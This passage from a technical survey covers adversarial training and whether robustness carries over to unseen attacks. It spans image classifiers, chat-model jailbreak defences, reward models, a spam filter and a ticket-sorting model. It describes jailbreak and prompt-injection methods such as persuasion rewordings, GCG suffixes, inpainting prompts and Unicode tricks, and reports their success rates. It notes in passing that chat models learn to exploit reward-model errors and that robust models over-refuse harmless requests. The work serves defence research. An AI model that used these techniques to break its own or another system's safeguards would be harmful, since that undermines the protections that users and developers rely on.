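Training on a randomly chosen attack worked about as well as averaging over the attacks and took a quarter of the time. Worst-case training gained seven points against an attacker who can choose among the attacks, but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. This gain does not show in the mean over the attacks.

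### Conflicts between types of change

The question goes back to image classifiers that resisted one type of change but failed against another. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against small changes to every pixel, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose for each image between that attack and one that makes larger changes to fewer pixels. Training on whichever attack was more damaging for each image raised this to 61.1%. Models trained against only one attack reached 71.0% on the first and 66.2% on the second, so a single model could have reached 66.2% if resisting one attack did not conflict with resisting the other.

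Tramèr and Boneh also constructed a task in which the conflict is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ equals y with probability $p_0$ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant α. A "spread" attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η. A "concentrated" attacker may change the features by a total of 2, split among them in any way.

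With α = 2 and 10,000 weak features, η = 0.02. For a positive example, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the sign of the sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The spread attacker can lower each feature by 0.04, which moves the average sum to −200 and cuts accuracy to 2.3%. The concentrated attacker can lower the sum by only 2 but can change the strong feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the spread attacker, and one that relies on the weak features resists the concentrated attacker.

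No classifier can resist both attacks. The spread attacker can shift the weak features of positive examples until their mean is −η, and the concentrated attacker can flip the strong feature of negative examples. In both groups, the strong feature is then +1 with probability $p_0$ and the weak features have mean −η. The groups have the same distribution but opposite labels, so a classifier's accuracy on one equals its error rate on the other. The same argument works with the classes swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

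Tramèr and Boneh point out that this task is much simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't show that real images must produce such a conflict. Some of the apparent conflict in their experiments came from weak attacks during training. When they trained on handwritten digits against three types of pixel change, the model learned to ignore any change below a threshold. This made the loss flat, so gradient attacks with larger changes had no useful gradient to follow. The model looked robust to them, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%.

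Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the search with a method called multi steepest descent. It repeatedly tries one step of every attack, keeps the result with the highest loss, and continues from there, so it can switch between types of change during the search.

| Accuracy under the worst of three types of change (%) | Average | Worst case | Multi steepest descent |
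|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34.9 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6 | 34.9 | 47.0 |

Worst-case training did worse than averaging on CIFAR-10, even though it trains directly on the objective being measured. The right objective evidently isn't enough if the search or the training settles on a poor solution. With the better search, training against all the attacks together reduced robustness only slightly on CIFAR-10. The model got 48.0% right under small changes to every pixel, compared with 50.7% for a model trained on those changes alone. On the digits, the corresponding figures were 62.7% and 90.3%, a large loss.

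An attacker may also combine attacks from the list. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier that kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker could either rotate and shift the image or add noise. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine the two, with both budgets scaled down to compensate. To protect against such combinations, a defender has to add them to the list.

### Combining rewording with continuous perturbations

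For chat models, *MixAT* joins two kinds of training that fail in different places. Its text attack is PAP, in which a language model rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion techniques. Its continuous attack is the one from CAT. With R(x) for the rewordings of a request x, the perturbation set is

$$R(x) + B(0,\epsilon) = \{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\}$$

where x′ + δ means the embeddings of the reworded text plus a small shift. For each batch, training starts from rewordings with probability one half and from the plain requests otherwise. It then takes ten gradient steps in the embeddings and updates the model with the same kind of three-part loss as CAT. Moving the centre of the ball to a reworded request lets a cheap search explore a region that CAT misses.

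The researchers tested the models on 40 harmful requests, both without an attack and under six attacks: PAP, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GCG and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Only PAP was part of the standard training. The table gives the success rate over these requests.

| Success rate over the set (%) | No defence | CAT | PAP only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
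| Mistral, 7 billion | 100 | 95 | 100 | 52.5 | – |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90 | 82.5 | 70 | 25 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 | – |

The paper's main claim is a rate below 20%, against more than 50% for earlier defences. This holds for four of the six models, but not for Llama 3 or Mistral. One earlier defence also did better than the claimed 50%, as a published Llama 3 model with targeted latent training had a rate of 40%. The improvement over either component alone is still large.

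Much of MixAT's robustness comes from applying rewordings and continuous perturbations to the same example. DualAT, a variant that uses them in separate batches, had an attack success rate of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT. Even a small share of rewordings lowered the rate on Zephyr sharply, from 75% with none to 22.5% when one batch in ten started from them.

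GCG accounts for most of the remaining failures. It succeeded on 22.5% of requests against the Llama 3 model, compared with 2.5% for PAIR and 0% for PAP. Putting GCG suffixes in 10% of the training examples cut GCG's success rate to 2.5%, but it lengthened Zephyr's training from about 2 hours to 16 on one H200 GPU. Each additional compute-intensive attack included in training would add a similar amount of time.

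Training Zephyr using MixAT without GCG cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT is cheaper than CAT because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760, even though each step takes about 50% longer. Generating all the attacks once, against the original model, raised the attack success rate over the set from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3, so the attacks need to be updated as the model changes during training.

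An attack success rate of zero on 40 requests can easily be luck. Attacks other than GCG and the human jailbreaks never broke the Zephyr model on those 40, but the same attacks together succeeded on 6.7% of the full set of 240. Robustness also came with more refusals of harmless requests. The Llama 3 model answered only 40% of those in XSTest, down from 98% before training.

The settings in which a model runs affect these figures:

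- **Quantisation** stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The main results come from models trained and tested with 4-bit weights. Without quantisation, the rate over the set on Zephyr was 22.5% instead of 15% for MixAT and 90% instead of 67.5% for CAT, so the main figures are somewhat flattering.
- **Temperature** controls how randomly a model samples its replies. The researchers sampled ten replies to each request from the Llama 3 model. A higher temperature hardly changed the average success rate, but it raised the chance that at least one of the ten replies was harmful.
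- **Chat templates** are the markers that format a conversation for the model. The researchers tested their effect on multiple-choice questions. R2D2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 56.1% without the template and 47.8% with it, while the undefended Zephyr model scored about 56% either way. MixAT's score also stayed at about 56%. An evaluation without the template would have missed the damage from R2D2.

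### Does training on one attack protect against the others?

Judging whether a reply is harmful adds noise to all these results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by studying transformers that score text. Retrievers and rerankers score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models score how good a chat reply is. An attack succeeds if, for example, a reply that people rejected outscores the one they preferred, which a program can check.

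The researchers trained each type of model against one kind of attack at a time and then against several. Their combined training perturbs the embeddings of every text and, to save computation, adds one randomly chosen text attack. For the edits and swaps in the table, the attacker could take up to 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each step.

| Attack success rate on reward models (%) | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
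|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The attacks conflict less here than the image results might suggest. Every kind of training helped at least a little against every attack, and the combined model beat the specialised models on typos and gradient-guided swaps. Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

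Results for rerankers were more mixed. Training on inserted text cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. Training on typos made inserted sentences slightly more successful. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 94.5% of the time against the combined model, compared with 88.3% against the specialised one. Tamber and colleagues conclude that defences against swaps don't reliably protect against inserted text, or vice versa.

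The combined reward model is still far from resisting all the attacks. Plausible word swaps alone beat it 97% of the time, so the success rate over the full set of attacks is at least that high. Training did slow the swaps, raising the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83. The high success rates are partly due to the generous attack budget, and a smaller one would have made every model look safer.

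When developers use a reward model to train a chat model, the chat model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained chat models with 8 billion parameters on ordinary and on adversarially trained reward models. When the adversarial training was of medium strength, a language-model judge preferred replies from the chat models trained on the adversarially trained reward models in about 46% of comparisons, and replies from the other chat models in 40% to 43%. This small advantage suggests that the extra robustness is useful outside the attack tests.

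### Adding new attacks to the list

People keep finding new attacks after a model is in use. Training only on the newest attack takes little compute, but the model can lose robustness to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 69.7% accuracy under one limit on pixel changes. This fell to 45.5% after they trained it further on distorted shapes alone. When they then trained it on another type of pixel change, its accuracy on distorted shapes fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. After they also trained it on colour shifts, its accuracy was 2.5% against an attacker who could pick any of the four attacks.

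Going back to old attacks during training prevents most of this. When each batch used one attack from the whole list, chosen more often if the model did badly on it, accuracy under the worst of the four was 29.4%. Dai and colleagues raised it to 34.9% by also penalising attacks for moving the model's output scores. Let $\Delta_i(x)$ be the furthest that attack i can move the scores for input x. The gap between the expected losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ under two attacks then satisfies, with high probability,

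$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_1(x_j)+\Delta_2(x_j)\big) + D$$

where n is now the number of sampled inputs, M measures how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model must do about equally well under both. The whole sequence took 26.9 hours, compared with 61.1 for worst-case training from scratch, which reached 37.4%. On the two other image collections in the study, training from scratch was the better choice.

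Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, automated the growth of the list for chat models. They train an attacker model and a defender model in turn:

1. GPT-4o reads ten research papers on jailbreaks and extracts their strategies. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, turns these into prompts for harmful requests.
2. The attacker studies its failed prompts, proposes new strategies and tries again. Two other models judge the replies. The researchers train the attacker on its successes, while the defender stays fixed.
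3. The defender learns to refuse the prompts that succeeded. Its training also includes ordinary conversations, to keep it useful.
4. The next round starts with the new attacker and the new defender.

The first defender already had Circuit Breakers, a strong defence. To limit forgetting, each round starts again from that original model and trains it on the stored attacks, instead of continuing from the latest version.

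Wang and colleagues ran two rounds. They tested each pair on 100 new harmful requests, made eight attempts at each, and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked.

| | Requests broken (%) |
|---|---|
| Original attacker, original defender | 55 |
| Attacker after round 1, original defender | 73 |
| Attacker after round 1, defender after round 1 | 4 |
| Attacker after round 2, defender after round 1 | 9 |
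| Attacker after round 2, defender after round 2 | 7 |

The model kept its earlier resistance, at least on the attacks tested. Before the first round, an attack that hides requests in computer code succeeded 68.5% of the time. After the second round, neither this attack nor the five other familiar ones in the test ever succeeded. Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the attackers' successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second.

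Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The second defender cut the success rate only from 9% to 7%, a difference of two requests. The final 7% is probably too low, because the attacker had been trained against the previous defender but not yet against the new one. In the round before, such training had raised its success rate from 4% to 9%. An attack from outside the ten papers, which adapts its prompt to the target, still succeeded against the final defender 38% of the time, down from 100% at the start.

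## Does resistance to known attacks extend to unknown ones?

Although Wang and colleagues kept adding to their list of attacks, their chat model remained vulnerable to one that wasn't on it. Researchers can't test a model against attacks that don't exist yet, so evidence about unknown attacks has to come from held-out attacks and from mathematics.

### What a perfect record on a list implies

Suppose a model M resists every attack on a list. Let Q be the set of all inputs that the attacks tried on M, together with the ordinary inputs used to measure its clean accuracy. Now imagine another model, M′, that has the same outputs and gradients as M on Q but fails on every other input. If the attacks make the same random choices, they get the same responses from M′ as from M, so they try the same inputs and fail again. Both models have the same measured clean accuracy, and the listed attacks have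 a success rate of zero against each. But M′ fails against any new attack that produces an input outside Q.

Nobody would build M′ deliberately, and trained networks usually behave similarly on similar inputs, but the results on the list can't show that a network will do so for a particular new attack. We need some further reason to expect it. The new attack might produce only inputs that the model already handles, for instance because a certificate covers them all. Or the old and new attacks might exploit the same weakness in the model, so that repairing it stops both. A shared weakness would explain why, in experiments by Howe and colleagues, training on GCG suffixes also protected classifiers against BEAST suffixes, but not against GCG strings at the front of the text.

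### When the defender knows the perturbation set

Learning theory describes more precisely what a defender can learn from examples. It starts with a class of rules, such as all the classifiers that one network architecture can represent. The robust error of a rule is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change makes the rule wrong.

Theorists measure the size of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, without an attacker, a finite VC dimension guarantees that some finite number of examples is enough. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that the same holds for robust learning with any perturbation set, provided the learner knows the set. However, the number of examples can grow exponentially with the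 VC dimension, and the learner sometimes has to choose a rule from outside the class.

A small version of their counterexample shows why. It has 30 legitimate emails, each with its own separate set of permitted variants. The class contains one rule for every choice of ten emails. Each rule labels all 30 originals correctly but mislabels one variant of each of its ten emails. No two rules mislabel the same variant, so the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

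Suppose that only 20 of the 30 emails ever turn up in practice. One rule in the class is perfectly robust on them, because its ten failures all belong to the other ten emails. A learner trained on ten of the 20 can avoid the rules that fail on those ten. But its training data doesn't show which ten of the 20 unseen emails will turn up, so on average five of its rule's ten failures will belong to emails that do. Its robust error therefore averages 5 out of 20, or 25%, compared with zero for the best rule in the class.

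The learner can avoid this problem by taking a majority vote among any three rules. No two of them fail on the same variant, so the vote is always right, but it is not a rule in the class. Adversarial training normally looks for a single set of weights in a fixed architecture, the kind of learning that fails in this example. The theorem shows that knowing the perturbation set and finding low loss on the training data may not be enough, but it doesn't show that real networks have the same problem.

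### When the defender doesn't know the set

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), the learner doesn't know which changes the attacker may make, but it can call on a perfect attack. Given any rule and any labelled example, a perfect attack either returns a permitted change that makes the rule fail or guarantees that none exists. The simplest algorithm works much like adversarial training:

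1. Run the attack against the current rule on each training example.
2. Whenever it finds a failure, give the changed input and its correct label to an online learner, an algorithm that revises its rule after each mistake.
3. Stop after a full pass through the examples without a failure.

If the class contains a rule that resists every permitted change, the algorithm must stop. The best online learner makes at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force while still leaving some rule in the class consistent with every label. To get a robust error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of examples of order

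$$\frac{L+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

L can be much larger than the VC dimension. For example, a spam filter might score each message and block those that score above a cutoff. With a million possible cutoffs, the VC dimension is 1 but L is about 20, since each mistake can rule out half of the remaining cutoffs. Montasser and colleagues proved that in this case, for some perturbation sets, a learner needs at least about ten calls to the attack, even if it knows the exact distribution of ordinary messages. If the cutoff can be any real number, L is infinite and no fixed number of calls is enough. A learner that knows the perturbation set could still succeed, because the VC dimension remains 1.

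The guarantee is much weaker for real attacks, which are imperfect. The learner can keep revising its rule until one survives many attacks in a row. A rule that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of surviving 300 independent attacks, so a long streak without a failure is good evidence that the failure rate is low. But this evidence applies only to future runs of the same attack, and only if the attack doesn't change over time. Montasser and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the same perturbation set may succeed far more often. They leave open when resistance to the training attack extends to a different one.

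They have a more encouraging result for defenders who can update a model after release. If the defender learns of every successful attack and its correct label, at most L attacks will succeed, even if the attacker keeps changing methods. In the example with a million cutoffs, the attacker would succeed about 20 times. This supports the practice of adding new attacks to the training list, but the result is hard to apply to a large transformer, because the bound may be extremely large and it assumes that some setting of the weights resists every attack. Even one successful attack may also be too many if the harm is serious.

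None of these theorems is about adversarial training as developers practise it. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee that such training generalises even to new runs of the attack it used. Kumano later proved one for linear transformers, but with the same attack in training and testing.

### Held-out attacks on a spam filter

Since theory leaves the question open, the next best evidence comes from keeping some attacks out of training. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, did this with BERT, a 2018 transformer that developers often use for classification. They set aside 10,000 of their 67,010 text messages for testing and trained BERT on the rest.

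One study tested nine attacks on spam messages. Six make visible changes, such as a misspelling or an extra space in a word that is common in spam. The other three change how the phone encodes or displays the text by inserting invisible characters, replacing letters with similar-looking ones from another alphabet, or reversing the display order. One version of BERT was trained on all nine attacks, and another on only two (inserted letters and invisible characters), with the other seven held out.

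| Spam caught (%) | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Inserted letters (in both training lists) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible characters (in both training lists) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Extra spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
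| Similar-looking symbols | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replaced words | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Reversed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Letters from another alphabet | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Training on two attacks came within 2.3 points of training on all nine when tested on the five held-out attacks that make visible changes, but fell 19.8 points short on letters from another alphabet. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers well between similar attacks but poorly to attacks that change the encoding.

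The figures support a weaker conclusion. BERT already caught at least 94% of spam under the visible attacks before any adversarial training, so training could improve detection only slightly. A better measure of transfer is the share of full training's improvement that the smaller training list achieved. That share was half for extra spaces (2.3 of 4.6 points) and about two thirds for letters from another alphabet (38.4 of 58.2 points). This encoding attack had both the largest transfer and the largest remaining gap. The gap matters more to a defender, because one spam message in five still got through.

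The test was also easy for the retrained models, because Salman and colleagues reused attacked messages they had generated earlier instead of searching for new ones that would fool each retrained model. The set was so small that a gap of 2.3 points amounts to fewer than ten messages. Reversed display order is not a practical threat here, since messages altered in this way did not survive being sent between real phones.

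The team combined the BERT trained on two attacks with two older types of classifier and treated a message as spam if any of the three flagged it. This raised the share of spam caught under the other-alphabet attack, the worst case, to about 90%. The models split text into tokens differently, so a change that makes one miss a spam message may not make another miss it. This rule also blocks more legitimate messages, because a false alarm from any one model is enough to block a message.

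### Held-out attacks on a decision model

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) ran a larger test on Laya, an open transformer with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option. A company might use such a model to sort support tickets and let software act on the answer before anyone reads the ticket. An attacker could then write a ticket to push the model towards a particular option.

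Khan and P trained models on four families of attacks and held out nine others. The training families were direct instructions to pick an option, text that looks like a label, character noise, and long passages of neutral boilerplate. They trained each model on the same 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 extra ones containing attacks. For a control model, the extra examples were the same but without attacks, so any difference should come from the attacks and not the additional training. The table gives the control's attack success rate and the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

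| Held-out attacks | Control (%) | Instructions | Character noise | Boilerplate | All four families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences promoting an option | 34.3 | −30.0 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| Disguised instructions, floods naming an option | 16.5 | −9.6 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| New Unicode tricks | 34.7 | −2.2 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| New boilerplate | 17.0 | +0.4 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
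| Change in clean accuracy | – | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 |

Training on instructions alone removed most of the success of new attack sentences, including fake reviewer approvals and text formatted to look like the model's own answer. Training only on label-like text worked almost as well. Clean accuracy changed little, and the confidence intervals for its changes all include zero.

An experiment on the model's weaknesses helps explain this transfer. Before this training, a sentence saying that the answer was definitely *not* a certain option still made Laya choose that option 32% of the time, while an instruction that named no option worked only 5% of the time. So the attack depends mainly on an option's name appearing in the text, and the training examples and new sentences all named one. The model may also have learned to discount added text in general, since training on boilerplate without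 instructions nearly halved the success of the new sentences.

Adversarial training gave little protection against character attacks. The paper's headline drop in attack success, from 25% to 20%, averages Unicode tricks with new boilerplate, and the boilerplate accounts for most of the improvement. Training on all four attack families lowered the success rate of Unicode tricks by only 3 points. Even training directly on character noise cut that family's success rate by just 5.8 points, and it made the model more vulnerable to new boilerplate.

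In the spam study, by contrast, direct training nearly eliminated the other-alphabet attack. The difference might come from the amount of training data or the strength of the changes. Salman and colleagues altered about 2,000 spam messages for training and limited visible changes to one character per keyword, while some of Khan and P's edits altered every character in the text. Such heavy edits break familiar words into many unfamiliar tokens, and Laya's loss of correct answers closely tracked the increase in tokens. Neither study shows that training can't defend against character attacks.

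Cleaning the text before the model reads it worked much better. A program that converts unusual characters to standard ones cut the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%. But Khan and P wrote this program with the full list of attacks in mind. A version they based only on the training families cut the rate only to 23.7%. Handwritten rules, like training, therefore protect best against known attacks.

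An attacker who can try several strings on each text also succeeds much more often than the averages suggest. On the model trained on all four families, the average held-out attack string that promotes an option succeeded 5% of the time. When Khan and P gave the attacker the best of ten strings for each text, the rate was 26%, and with all 34 strings it was 58%. If each string had an independent 5.3% chance of success, at least one of the 34 would succeed about 84% of the time. The lower observed rate means that successful attacks cluster on certain texts, but more than half of the texts were still vulnerable to at least one string.

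Khan and P wrote all the attacks themselves, with at most five templates in most families, and trained each defended model only once. Held-out attacks written by someone else might give different results. Real attackers can also study a defence and then look for new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt in this way beat many defences that had passed fixed tests.

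### Missing prompts and missed perturbations

Hu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why adversarial training can leave a chat model vulnerable. The training prompts may not cover some ways of asking for harmful content, or the search for adversarial changes may miss the worst one near a prompt they do cover. A better search over embeddings solves only the second problem. For example, if the training data contain requests only in the present tense, the model may learn to resist every small change to them and still answer the same requests in the past tense.

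Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both problems. It starts from harmful answers and uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model, to sample prompts that could plausibly have produced them. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the undefended model and kept the 16 whose replies were most harmful. They then applied continuous adversarial training, as in CAT, to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

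| Attack success rate on Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (%) | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated plain requests | Inpainting | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Targeted latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
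| Diffusion prompts without continuous attacks | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

No attack except inpainting had a success rate above 13% against CAT, so a tester who left inpainting out would have overestimated CAT's robustness. Inpainting draws on about a thousand prompts, and a behaviour counts as broken if any of them works. The number of attempts can't fully explain inpainting's higher success rate, though, because Best-of-N also had 1,000 attempts per behaviour and never succeeded against CAT.

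Inpainting prompts that Hu and colleagues found using Llama 3 also worked on five other models, much more often than GCG suffixes did. These prompts resemble text that any model trained on similar data might continue with a harmful answer, so they don't depend on the peculiarities of one network as GCG suffixes do. This fits the idea that CAT's weakness comes from the prompts it trains on.

The two parts of DAT protect against different attacks. Training on diffusion prompts without continuous attacks held inpainting's success rate to 23% but left Best-of-N's at 88%. Training on ordinary prompts with continuous attacks gave almost the opposite result. Combining the two parts held every attack to 32% or less, although it did slightly worse on inpainting than diffusion prompts alone. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate over the set was 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT with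 GCG and 93% for CAT.

Training on more diffusion prompts, or on more effective ones, improved resistance to inpainting. In a separate set of runs, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22% as the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16. Training on the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 stopped inpainting on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt stopped it on 46%, more than training on the 16 least effective.

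These comparisons favour DAT because its training prompts came from the same diffusion method as the inpainting attack. The harmful behaviours in the test came from a different collection, so the model had not simply memorised the answers, but inpainting was a known attack for DAT and not for CAT or MixAT. The drop from 88% to 36% therefore shows the benefit of adding a strong attack to training, and is little evidence of robustness to attacks that nobody has thought of.

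A fairer comparison uses only the four attacks that neither CAT nor DAT had in training. Given the success rate of each attack on its own, the rate over these four must be between 13% and 17% for CAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT. On this evidence, the two methods are about equally robust to unfamiliar attacks. The paper motivates its method with translation and past-tense rewording, but the five attacks in this test included neither.

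Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the loss on diffusion prompts can be from the loss on real ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{diffusion}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Each R is the average loss under the worst permitted perturbation, taken over either real prompts or diffusion prompts. The number ε measures how much the two prompt distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. For ε = 0.05, the two averages would be within 0.1M of each other. At ε = 1, the bound allows any difference.

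The theorem shows what good coverage would achieve, but nobody knows ε for real language, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the training distribution. The bound also applies to an average. If one kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 harmful requests, a model could fail on every prompt of that kind with almost no effect on R, and an attacker could then use that kind every time.

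### Do new attacks recombine old skills?

A defender can't train a model on every possible prompt, but there may be far fewer kinds of attack than prompts. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is a tactic such as presenting a request as academic research or claiming to have authority. If they are right, a defender could prepare a model for future attacks by training it on new combinations of old skills.

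To test this, the researchers used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. They compressed these into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives. Each skill is then approximately a weighted sum of a few primitives $d_k$:

$$s \approx \sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } w_k = 0$$

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* built its dictionary from attacks dated before 15 August 2024 and tested it on later ones. Explaining a skill from the later attacks took only about five to seven primitives on average. As more attacks were added to the dictionary, its score for explaining unseen skills rose and then levelled off. The researchers see this as a sign that truly new skills are becoming rare.

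Dabas and colleagues' training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), combines several primitives to rewrite a harmful request and trains the model to resist the result. The 397 primitives form 78,606 pairs and about 80 billion sets of five, so training can cover only a tiny sample and the model has to generalise from it. They report that ASCoT substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including ones that spread over several turns of a conversation, and kept refusals of harmless requests low. They also found that covering more primitives mattered more than adding more examples of the same ones.

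Splitting the attacks by date gives a better test than splitting them at random, which would put near-copies of the same attack on both sides. But the later attacks came from the same research community as the earlier ones, and researchers often build on published methods. The reconstruction is also weaker evidence if the same primitives can describe non-attack text well, since a large enough dictionary can describe almost anything.

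A model may also fail to resist a new attack that can be explained in terms of old skills. In the Laya experiments, new sentences that promote an option look like recombinations of old ones, and training on the old ones stopped most of the new ones. The new Unicode tricks look like recombinations too, since character noise in the training data already included invisible characters and similar-looking letters, but training on that noise lowered their success rate by only 3.7 points. Two attacks can seem alike to a person and still affect the model differently, because the model receives tokens, not the appearance of the text.

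The inpainting results are harder to interpret. MixAT trained on rewordings that used 40 persuasion techniques, yet inpainting still broke it on 77% of behaviours. Perhaps 40 techniques were too few, which would support the emphasis on covering more skills. Or perhaps the prompts that a diffusion model samples to fit a harmful answer use no recognisable tactic that a dictionary could include. Testing an ASCoT model against inpainting would help decide between these explanations.

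New attacks may share the underlying harmful request with known ones, as well as skills. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects some of a chat model's attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and rescales their outputs. This is not adversarial training, but it also learns from examples. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after learning from plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% after learning from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks together. The attack examples may have added so little because the model could already recognise the harmful request inside each attack and only needed to respond to it more strongly. If so, the defence would offer little protection against an attack that hides the request so well that the model does not recognise it.

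## What does robustness cost on ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training has appeared to hurt performance on ordinary inputs a little in some experiments and a lot in others. The spam filters of Howe and colleagues, the injury filter of Ziegler and colleagues, and Khan and P's decision model kept nearly all their accuracy on such inputs. Several image classifiers lost a lot of accuracy, and many chat models began refusing harmless requests. Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether making a classifier robust has to reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

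### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task on which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate on clean inputs. The task has the same features as Tramèr and Boneh's example of conflicting attacks: one strong feature that equals the label y with probability p, and d weak features with mean ηy and variance 1. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε.

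With p = 0.95, 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The average thus predicts the label better than the strong feature does. However, an attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can give the average the wrong sign almost every time, as in the earlier example, while hardly affecting the strong feature.

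The difficulty lies in inputs where the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, the strong feature is the one that is wrong. Under attack it is usually the weak ones, and the classifier can't tell which case it is in. Suppose it sides with the weak features in a share c of these disagreements. If we treat the weak features as always right before the attack and always wrong after it, then

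$$\text{clean accuracy} = p+(1-p)c, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = p(1-c)$$

| Share of disagreements in which the classifier follows the weak features | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 99 | 19 |
| 20% | 96 | 76 |
| 0% | 95 | 95 |

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the clean error rate is δ, accuracy under attack is at most

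$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data can't raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

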